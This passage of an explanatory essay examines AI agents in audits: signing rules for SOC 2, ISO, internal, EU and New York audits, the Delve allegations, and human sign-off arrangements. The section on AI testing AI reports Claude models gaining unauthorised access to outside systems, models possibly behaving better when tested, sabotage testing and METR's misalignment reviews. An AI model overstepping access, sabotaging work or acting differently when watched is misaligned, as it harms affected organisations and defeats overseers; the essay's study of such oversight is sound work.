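The slogan that AI cannot audit itself also combines different claims. No AI system, person or company should certify its own reliability. That rule doesn't prevent one AI system from checking another, which Huang and colleagues' tests showed it can do, though not perfectly. Nor does it prevent an AI from testing Aldermoor's accounts, because the AI would be auditing a separate company.

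A reader, Davis (2026), replied in June with *'AI cannot audit itself' — a response*. In October, Germer argued that recent failures to control AI errors at large firms supported his concerns. The title, *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026), appears to refer to Deloitte Australia's refunded report, which cost A$440,000, or roughly US$290,000. If so, the example supports a different conclusion, because no AI system was auditing itself. Deloitte's own staff were responsible for the report and failed to catch the invented references.

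Other writers focus on how people and AI should work together. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that an audit stays defensible if the people running it know which answers to hand back to a human. Rapps (2026) suggests in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality* that distrust of AI could make the whole audit more transparent. A firm that must show why it accepted an agent's valuation of the pump parts might reasonably have to do the same for a valuation by one of its own managers.

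## Audits other than those of company accounts

Whether a human must decide what an audit report concludes depends on the kind of audit. Security reports and accredited certificates require human decisions, much as audits of company accounts do. Among legally required audits, New York City's bias audits of hiring software come closest to allowing a report that no human has considered. Outside reviews of the leading AI developers mostly rest on private agreements, so the developer and the reviewer can largely decide how much to leave to AI.

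| Kind of audit | Who may issue the report | Must a human decide? | Who answers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 security report | A licensed accounting firm | Yes | The accounting firm |
| Accredited ISO certificate | An accredited certification body | Yes | The certification body, which can lose its accreditation |
| Internal audit | Anyone the company appoints | Under professional standards, which most companies can ignore | Mostly the company itself |
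| EU audit of a large online platform | An independent organisation with proven expertise | In practice, yes | Mostly the platform |
| New York City bias audit | An independent "person or group" | Probably not | The employer |
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | Usually the AI system's own provider | A person must sign | The provider, and any outside body involved |
| Outside review of an AI developer | Whoever the developer lets in | No general rule | The reviewer, mainly through its reputation |

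### SOC 2 security reports

Suppose Aldermoor starts an online service that monitors its customers' pumps. An American water company that wants to know its data will be safe asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An accountant examines Aldermoor's controls against the AICPA's criteria for security and, if Aldermoor chooses, for related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

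Under the AICPA's attestation standards, only a licensed accounting firm that is independent of Aldermoor may issue the report. The firm signs it, and an engagement partner takes responsibility for the work. AI agents can do much of the testing, but a report at level 4 would therefore not meet the standards.

SOC 2 work is easier to automate than an audit of accounts because most of the evidence is digital. Suppose Aldermoor has a rule that departing employees lose their access within a day. Software can check every case by comparing the list of leavers with the open accounts, but it will miss a contractor whom nobody put on the list.

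The safeguards are weaker than for audits of company accounts. Customers ask for SOC 2 reports, but the law generally does not require them, and PCAOB inspectors do not examine them. Instead, another accounting firm reviews the issuing firm's work, normally every three years. A state licensing board can discipline a firm that issues a bad report, and clients can sue it.

### The Delve allegations

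Delve, a start-up, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar assessments. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who had worked for one of its clients alleged that Delve faked much of this work (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to this writer, the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and audit firms approved them without proper testing.

TechCrunch, the business magazine Inc. and MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), all reported the accusations. Their coverage confirms what the writer alleged and how Delve responded, but not that the allegations are true. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

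Delve called the post "misleading" and inaccurate, according to AIChief, a site that covers AI products. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities between clients' reports to standard industry templates. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve, and several clients said they were moving to competitors. By April, Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering clients free repeat audits. Its chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP.

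The template defence is good for some parts of a SOC 2 report and poor for others. Much of the wording of an opinion is standard, and Aldermoor has to describe its own systems, so software can reasonably draft both. But the report also lists each test the auditor did and what it found. If a draft stated, before anyone had compared the lists, that Aldermoor had removed every leaver's access on time, that conclusion could not rest on the evidence.

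This would be just as wrong if a person had written the draft. KPMG's trial agents also drafted conclusions, but only after analysing the company's data. An inspector could look for this difference in a file by comparing when a conclusion first appeared with when the test behind it was done. The inspector could also count how often the audit firm changed or rejected the software's drafts. A firm that had approved 500 drafts without correcting any would need to explain why.

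If the allegations are true, the licensing rule did not protect the people who relied on these reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the legal and regulatory risk. A client in Aldermoor's position might have promised the water company that an independent firm had tested its security. It would then have to answer for that promise.

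### ISO certification

DeepDelver's accusations also covered certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such a certificate confirms that an organisation's management system (its policies, responsibilities and routine checks) meets a published standard. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the bodies that certify companies' management systems. Its 2015 edition defines an auditor as a person. The auditors visit the company and report their findings, and a different person or committee then decides whether to grant the certificate. So at least two people have to consider the case, and an AI agent can assist them but cannot replace either.

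The separation is a useful safeguard if AI agents collect most of the evidence, because the person who decides has not spent a week working with the agent and may be more willing to question it. But this person normally works from the audit file, so both they and the auditor can miss an error that is not visible in the file.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including requirements on their auditors' knowledge of AI. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it regulates who controls the auditor but does not cover the risk that the auditor's AI shares a model with the AI it examines. A certificate for an AI management system shows that a company has an orderly way of managing its AI. It does not certify that any particular AI system is safe or accurate, though it is easy to misread that way.

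A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, checks certifiers and can suspend their accreditation. But in most countries an unaccredited business can still sell ISO certificates. A business that let software grant them with no human involved would breach ISO/IEC 17021-1, but it might not break any law as long as it did not mislead its customers. Informed buyers would have good reason to reject the certificates.

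### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company they examine and report to its board or audit committee. They are independent of the department under review, but not of the company. They do not need a licence to do this work.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, publishes standards that make the head of internal audit responsible for final reports. That person must review and approve each report before it goes out, and remains responsible even after delegating that review. A report that an AI agent wrote and sent to the board by itself would not meet these standards.

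Most companies can choose whether to follow these standards, although banks and some other regulated businesses have less freedom. Aldermoor could let an agent examine every payment overnight and email its conclusions to the directors, and it would probably break no law. If the agent missed a fraud, most of the loss would fall on Aldermoor, which chose to take the risk. This makes internal audit a sensible place to try out AI agents with little supervision. The directors still have to run the company with reasonable care, and could not blame the agent if they had ignored obvious warnings.

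An internal audit is a weaker check when its subject is an AI agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a typical case, in which a company's own audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the supplier's logs. They calculate that this audit reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure depends on values they assumed, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. In their model, this kind of audit also finds nothing in half the types of fault they considered, and that result does not depend on the assumed values.

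### Large online platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the service has met its duties under the Act, such as the duty to assess how its recommendation system might spread illegal content, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

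The auditor must be an organisation with proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to do the work, but it does not need an accounting licence. It must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result.

Article 37 refers to organisations and does not expressly require a human to form the opinion. The European Commission's more detailed rules come closer to requiring this. They require reasonable assurance, and their report template has spaces for a signature and for the name and responsibilities of every member of the audit team, so an organisation with no people could not complete it. The template does not specify how much of the evidence those people must have read, so the audit could still be at level 3.

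If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond. The Commission can fine a platform that breaches the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whatever its auditor concluded. An auditor that gives the Commission misleading information risks a much smaller fine. The Act sets no penalty for an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong.

### Hiring software in New York City

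New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

Suppose Aldermoor opens an office in New York and uses software to choose whom to interview. The software selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The auditor divides the selection rate of each group by the rate of the most successful group:

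impact ratio for women = (45 ÷ 150) ÷ (80 ÷ 200) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. Aldermoor can publish the 0.75 ratio and keep using the software, although it could still face a discrimination claim.

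The city's rules define an independent auditor as "a person or group" capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything the audit covers. The auditor must have no part in developing or using the tool, no job with the employer or the supplier, and no financial interest in either. The rules do not require a licence or a signature.

An AI system could not be the auditor because it is neither a person nor a group of people. But a company counts as a person under the city's laws, and a company with capable staff could set up software that receives an employer's data, calculates the ratios and issues the report. Nothing in the text clearly requires any of the staff to look at the result. The text could also reasonably be read to require that an auditor capable of judgement exercise that judgement in each audit, though nobody seems to have tested this reading in court.

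Less is at stake than in a company audit because the report contains figures but no opinion on whether the tool is fair. Ordinary software can do the division, but choosing the data still takes some judgement. An auditor may use test data if an employer has too few records, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the applicants. If these choices are bad, the city can fine the employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but the law has no penalty for the auditor.

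### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that each system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Software for choosing job applicants is high-risk, and so are many systems used in education, lending and policing. EU lawmakers postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. As Zhao notes, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

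For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, so this is not an audit in the usual sense. An outside body approved by a national authority is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside assessment. AI agents could do nearly all of the provider's testing, but the provider must then issue a signed declaration of conformity that gives the signer's name and position. The Act doesn't require the signer to have any particular qualification or to have examined the tests.

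The provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by issuing the declaration. It can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as can an outside body that neglects its duties. The human signature matters less here than on an audit report, because it mainly confirms the provider's responsibility and adds no independent opinion.

### AI systems that test other AI systems

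AI developers already use AI agents to test their models on a scale that people could not match. One model can invent scenarios and play the user while another scores how the tested model behaved. Developers also use AI to search records of what their models have done.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. A contractor's security tests were supposed to run without internet access but were misconfigured. Anthropic had found the three incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company looked for more cases and found that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

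Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed all of these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. A person working 1,800 hours a year and spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 85 years to read them all.

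The company's first search missed the fourth incident because its set of records was incomplete, a problem familiar to auditors. Even a perfect reading of the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the incident. Staff discovered the gap while gathering transcripts requested by METR, an outside non-profit organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI.

The wider search is good evidence, but it isn't an audit, because Anthropic used its own model to examine its own models' conduct. The same applies to Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, which appears in the company's *Risk Report* (2026). Such a review may reveal real weaknesses, and publishing it is better than keeping it private, but no independent party vouches for it.

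### Why a test result is not an audit opinion

Independence would not turn a test result into an opinion either. Suppose an outside tester gives a model 300 chances to sabotage a task and it never does. By the factor of 3 used earlier for samples with no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

in situations like those tested. A model that does a million tasks could still sabotage almost 10,000 of them. The rate might also be higher in real use if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Whether the model is safe enough therefore depends on how harmful each failure would be, what other safeguards exist and how realistic the tests were. An opinion has to weigh all of these, and a score covers none of them.

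A test of the model Claude Mythos 5 shows how far a conclusion can go beyond test scores. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks were too easy to set one. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects that last several weeks. It based this judgement on the scores, the model's mistakes on harder instructions, the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic, so people could accept every score and still disagree with the judgement.

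Zhao proposes that a claim about an AI agent is auditable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these. Zhao's example, the claim that a person approves every external email, can pass if the firm adds these details, and an AI system could then apply the rule and report a verdict. Zhao adds that these verdicts "are not assurance opinions", since they leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. A developer can also choose claims that are easy to support and avoid the ones that matter most.

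### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports several times. These assessments are the closest thing AI developers have to an audit opinion, and people weighed the evidence and signed the results.

The October review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as their best guess. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and relatively little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently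 ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also described their work as relatively lightweight and disclosed that they had relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have redacted the review or prevented its publication. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

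An auditor of company accounts could not have issued a clean opinion after reaching this combination of conclusions. If Aldermoor's evidence for its inventory were far from adequate, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, even if the figure was probably right. Jurkovic and colleagues were free to give a best guess and explain why it deserved limited confidence. For a question this uncertain, such a report is arguably more informative than a standard opinion. But a reader who remembers only that METR agreed will think the report gives more assurance than it does. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

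Two reviews in November were based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

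Company audit files are also confidential, so redaction alone does not make METR's work worse than an accountant's. But regulators inspect accountants' files, and no regulator routinely inspects METR's. METR would lose credibility if its opinion were careless, but it has no audit licence that could be revoked.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably fail the independence test that accountants have to meet, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. METR disclosed these ties itself. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any of METR's powers.

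METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence of mind, but it does not resolve the concerns about appearance or power. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which should give them better evidence than the October reviewers had, but the promise is voluntary. Aldermoor's auditor, by contrast, has a legal right to see the company's books and question its staff, and the directors commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly mislead the auditor.

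## Arrangements for joint human and AI sign-off

People and AI agents can already share the work of a company audit if a qualified person can stop a wrong opinion from being issued and properly considers whether to do so. Human review of every workpaper fits the rules most easily. A cheaper arrangement may catch as many errors by combining a well-tested agent, a second AI system from another supplier, and human review concentrated on the riskiest work. A report that no human has considered cannot replace a company audit without new law.

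### What a valid sign-off needs

Suppose Aldermoor's agent has wrongly accepted the £600,000 of obsolete pump parts at cost. The partner's sign-off protects shareholders only if the partner is likely to notice the error and can act on it. This requires five things:

1. A competent, named person. The partner must know enough about valuing stock to doubt the agent's conclusion. The FRC wants reviewers who can recognise a tool's likely mistakes, and for some tools this takes specialist knowledge. A name tells a regulator whom to question.
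2. Access to the evidence. The partner needs the sales and returns records as well as the agent's summary of them.
3. Time to examine it.
4. Authority to withhold the opinion. In the audit protocol that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, AI systems may gather evidence and suggest hypotheses, but only a named human who can refuse may issue the opinion. Software that released the report at midnight unless the partner objected would fail this condition, because silence is not a decision.
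5. A record of what the person decided and why. Without one, an inspector cannot distinguish a partner who thought about the parts from one who clicked a button.

Existing rules cover some of these conditions better than others. Licensing law deals with competence, and documentation standards deal with the record. The partner must determine that the team has enough time, but no standard sets a minimum time for reviewing an AI agent's work. Any partner can refuse to sign, though a firm that punishes partners for missed deadlines weakens that authority in practice.

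### How review time changes the result

The best agent in the main comparison by Huang and colleagues failed 31% of its attempts at a workpaper. At that rate, Aldermoor's eight workpapers would include on average

8 × 0.31 = 2.48

defective ones, or about 2.5. A reviewer who finds and corrects 80% of them leaves about 0.5. One who finds 50% leaves about 1.2.

Both catch rates are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured how many errors auditors find when they review AI workpapers. "Defective" means only that at least one checked point is wrong, and the accounts may still be free of material error.

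Reviewers need more time to find more errors. Suppose a reviewer who has not yet found the defect in a workpaper has an even chance of finding it in each additional hour. After *t* hours, the chance that they have missed it is 0.5 to the power *t*.

| Time per workpaper | Total time | Defects found | Defective workpapers left | Chance that all eight are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 2.5 | 5% |
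| 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 6% | 2.3 | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 4 hours | 29% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 50% | 1.2 | 26% |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | about 19 hours | 80% | 0.5 | 60% |

Nineteen hours is a lot of reading, but it is less time than the work itself would take. The auditors who worked with Huang and colleagues estimated that preparing a comparable set of eight workpapers by hand would take 34 to 56 hours, before any review.

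When the partner spends five minutes on each of the eight workpapers, review becomes a formality. The log would record that the partner opened every workpaper, but the review raises the chance that all eight are sound only from 5% to 6%.

Careful people can end up in this position too. A manager with 600 hours for review in the busy season can give 32 audits the full 19 hours each. Once agents do the trainees' work, the firm can take on more audits without hiring more trainees, and it may be tempted to give the same manager 150. Each audit then gets four hours of review, and about 1.8 defective workpapers get through.

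### Five arrangements compared

The table applies the same assumptions to five ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Human review | Defective workpapers left | Lawful now for company accounts? | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A human reviews every workpaper | 19 hours | 0.5 | Yes | The reviewer runs out of time or attention |
| 2. A certified tool, with review scaled to risk | 10 hours | 0.8 | Yes, if people consider every significant judgement | The firm's tests did not resemble this company |
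| 3. The AI escalates exceptions to a human | 5 hours | 1.3 | Only for routine tests | The agent does not flag its own mistakes |
| 4. A second AI repeats key tests before a human decides | 10 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | 0.4 | Yes, on the same condition as arrangement 2 | Both systems read the same bad data |
| 5. An AI-only report with a weaker label | None | 2.5 | No | Readers mistake it for an audit |

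**Reviewing everything.** KPMG's trial came close to this arrangement, since staff checked the agents' work throughout. Kobie reports that KPMG's Cath Burnet said the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits. KPMG's (2026) announcement of its new American platform describes auditors directing and reviewing workflows that agents run. That could mean arrangement 1 or 2, depending on how much of the agents' work the auditors read.

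**Scaling review to risk.** Agents make more errors in some audit areas than in others. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 met every checked point on payables and 99% on cash, but only 88% on revenue and 89% on receivables. Suppose that at Aldermoor the agent has a 6% chance of getting each of the three routine workpapers wrong (plant, payables, and cash and borrowings) and a 46% chance for each of the other five. The expected number of defective workpapers is still about 2.5. Spreading ten hours of review evenly over all eight would leave an expected 1.0 defective workpapers, while spending two hours on each of the five riskier ones would leave 0.8.

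The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the FRC's AI guidance creates no new auditing standards, so people must still consider every significant judgement.

This arrangement also depends on firms knowing how their tools perform. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an FRC review of the six largest UK firms, which found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm can start monitoring this by releasing an agent to a few teams first. The FRC notes that such teams often do the conventional tests in full as well, which lets the firm compare the results.

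**Escalating exceptions.** Schindler is right that an audit is easier to defend if the system refers the right questions to people. Suppose the agent flags 60% of its defective workpapers and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones, which comes to about two of the eight. A reviewer who spends 2 hours 20 minutes on each flagged workpaper needs about five hours, and 1.3 defective workpapers remain. Spreading those five hours over all eight would leave 1.6, so escalation makes better use of the reviewer's time if the flags are accurate.

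If the agent flagged only 20% of its defective workpapers, the reviewer would finish in about two and a half hours and 2.1 defective ones would remain. The audit would look cleaner because it had fewer flags, even though more defects remained. This is a realistic concern because the agents that Huang and colleagues tested tended not to leave items open even when evidence was missing.

Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) describes a planned pilot of agents that choose and oversee other AI tools, including in revenue testing. Such an agent could also decide what a person sees, so a firm would need to test what the agent leaves out.

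The law allows firms to use escalation for matching invoices, but it cannot be the only way a significant judgement reaches the partner. Firms that want to use escalation more widely could try it first under supervision. Jones reports that the FRC has announced an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox, where firms can test real uses with the regulator's input.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose having a second AI system, from a different supplier, repeat the important tests and treating any disagreement as a finding. Their calculations, which rest on assumed values, favour this over adding a second agent that runs on the same model. Combining several suppliers' models with fixed-rule software gives the highest calculated catch rate, 85.9%.

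In Huang and colleagues' review tests, the best AI reviewer reduced the number of defective workpapers by 47%. At that rate, Aldermoor would have 1.3 defective workpapers left before any human review and about 0.4 after the ten hours of targeted review under arrangement 2, slightly fewer than after 19 hours of reading everything.

The estimate is probably optimistic, because errors that get past two AI systems may also be harder for people to spot, and because randomly chosen models wrote the drafts in the tests. The reviewer would have had less to correct if the best model had written every draft. Some workpapers also got worse after AI review, so the second system should report differences to a person and leave the first workpaper unchanged.

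Running the second system costs little. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $3.30 per workpaper, or about $26 for eight. The larger costs are testing a second supplier's product and resolving disagreements. If both systems read the same incomplete export of Aldermoor's invoices, they will agree and both be wrong, so a person should first check that the export is complete.

Accountants already offer a weaker report than an audit, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out tests the client has chosen and report the findings without an opinion. From an AI-only version, Aldermoor's bank might learn that an agent compared 1,200 invoices with bank receipts and found 14 that did not match. The bank would have to decide what this meant for its loan.

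The seller could back the report with insurance or a bond that would pay the bank up to £500,000 if a finding were false. A bond suits factual findings better than opinions, because an arbitrator could settle most claims by checking the 1,200 receipts. However, as with an audit firm's insurance, one repeated fault could use up the cover, and exclusions for AI could make cover hard to buy.

A business can probably sell such a report today if it does not mislead anyone about what the report is. The business could not claim to follow the professional standards for agreed-upon procedures, because they require an accountant to take responsibility. The report also could not replace Aldermoor's statutory audit. Lawmakers could change that by letting AI systems issue audit opinions, or by exempting more companies from audit and requiring the weaker report instead. An exemption would be more honest,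 because nobody would have to call the report an audit.

### What a sign-off record would contain

The record should let an inspector check each of the five conditions. For the inventory workpaper, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | The engagement partner's name and licence number |
| AI work | Agent and version; it recalculated costs and accepted the obsolete parts at £600,000 |
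| Evidence opened | Two years of spares sales, the returns log, the current price list |
| Partner's own estimate | £430,000, written before opening the agent's conclusion |
| Second AI system | £450,000 |
| Time | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Decision | Rejected the agent's conclusion and asked the directors to reduce the value by £170,000 |
| Reason | Customers returned nearly a third of the parts sold |
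| Release | The partner approved the report after the directors made the correction |

The system should automatically log the evidence opened and the time, but neither entry proves that the partner was paying attention, because a document can stay open without being read. An estimate that the partner wrote first and a reason that refers to the returns are harder to fake. The partner can write less about routine matching, where one entry could cover the whole test.

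*How the PCAOB Can Promote Technology Use in Auditing* (Bramwell, 2025) describes an outside working group's recommendations, which included standardised audit documentation and digital signatures. A digital signature on each entry would tie the decision to a person and reveal later changes. Standard fields would let a regulator search thousands of audits for partners who approved everything within minutes. The group also wanted educators to stress that people, not machines, must exercise judgement and scepticism. It completed its recommendations in May 2024, before the large firms put AI agents into their audits.

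### What to disclose to the public

The signed report looks the same to shareholders whether the partner spent 40 minutes or 19 hours on the workpapers. No rule seems to require auditors to disclose in the report how they used AI. A draft statement from the CCAB, an umbrella group for accountancy bodies in the UK and Ireland, advises accountants to be open with clients about AI, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*. Lenders are not the auditor's clients, however, so they might not learn how the auditor used AI.

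A short disclosure in Aldermoor's audit report could cover four points:

- AI agents drafted all eight workpapers, and another supplier's system repeated the tests of revenue and receivables.
- People reviewed five workpapers in full, for ten hours in total. The partner personally considered the obsolete parts, the warranty provision and going concern.
- In the firm's latest tests, the agent missed 5% of planted invoice errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct invoices.
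- The firm takes full responsibility for the opinion, including the work that AI systems did.

The third point gives both error rates because a system can detect every error by flagging everything, as Ghanem and Al-Bander observe. A dishonest manager might use very detailed figures to work out what the agent tends to miss, so the firm could publish rates for broad areas only and give the detailed figures to its regulator.

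Hours would be a poor measure of how much of an audit AI did. Audit firms already use them on the PCAOB's Form AP to show when other accounting firms did a substantial part of an audit. But the AI agents' median times for the eight workpapers in Huang and colleagues' tests add up to only 74 minutes. If people spent 100 hours on the rest of the audit, the agents would account for about 1% of the time, even though they drafted all eight workpapers.

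Disclosure could turn into standard wording that nobody reads, but including specific numbers reduces that risk. Some firms might also use disclosure as a disclaimer, and the statement of responsibility reduces that risk.

### Cost and pressure on fees

Using AI agents to prepare workpapers can still save money when people review the work properly. Suppose a trainee costs £60 an hour and a reviewer £120. Conventional workpapers take 45 hours to prepare and, on the same assumptions, 19 hours to review, for a total of about £5,000. With agents, the firm pays only for the review and about £20 of computing, or roughly £2,300 in total. Even if trainees' drafts needed only half as much review as the agents' work, the agents would save about 40%. These figures leave out the cost of building and testing the agents, which a large firm can spread over many audits but a small one cannot.

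The greater danger is that clients demand a larger fee cut than AI saves. Verdantix's *What Goes Around Comes Around*, an analyst's commentary on KPMG's argument that AI should lower audit fees, describes a split between people who expect lower prices and people who think human checking still accounts for most of the cost. If Aldermoor negotiated an 80% cut in the price of these workpapers, the remaining £1,000 would pay for about eight hours of review, and by the earlier formula the reviewer would find only half of the defects.

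Under the CCAB's draft statement, relying on an AI tool to cut costs at the expense of quality is a threat to an accountant's ethics. A firm could guard against this by setting the review hours before it negotiates the fee.

### False comfort

Another objection is that a human signature on AI work makes people trust the work more than they should. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* warns that generative AI produces polished, confident documents whether or not the underlying data is right. An unsure trainee may say so, but an audit memo invented by AI can look exactly like a real one. The article names no company where this led to a wrong audit opinion, and its author builds AI for auditors. Still, the warning is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

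Writing down an estimate first helps with judgements, but it would be impractical for thousands of invoices. For those, a firm could measure its reviewers as it measures its agents, by planting known errors in copies of completed workpapers and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found 40 of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 66% and 90%, and the firm would no longer need to assume 80%. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may also read more carefully.

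If the measured rate were 20%, the firm would have to give reviewers more time, change how they work or stop relying on them as a safeguard.

### Training future signatories

The same Accounting Today article raises the question of who will develop the judgement to sign an opinion if young accountants only supervise AI. Firms are already reducing human involvement in routine tests of payroll and revenue contracts, according to Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. In AB magazine's *Audit’s not-so-secret agents*, KPMG's global head of audit innovation says auditors are moving from doing the work to steering and reviewing it.

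The FRC's guidance mentions that human expertise could erode over time but does not address the issue, because the guidance covers only risks to the audits in which firms use the tools. That scope makes sense for a guide to tools, but it excludes this gradual risk.

Some people in the industry reply that technology will help trainees learn faster. This is plausible, since much of trainees' traditional work was repetitive. A trainee who discusses 50 difficult valuations may learn more than one who copies invoice numbers for months. However, recognising a good answer is a different skill from producing one, and nobody seems to have compared auditors trained in these two ways.

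A cautious firm could have a trainee complete one of the eight workpapers by hand on each audit, before seeing the agent's version. This would take about six hours and cost roughly £340 per audit. Over 20 audits a year, the trainee would get about 110 hours of practice, compared with 900 if they did all the workpapers. The firm would also learn how often trainees and agents make mistakes on the same work, a comparison Huang and colleagues could not provide.

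Firms under pressure on fees may skip having trainees complete workpapers without AI, because the benefit comes years later and the trainee may have left by then. Professional bodies could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of these workpapers for an audit licence.
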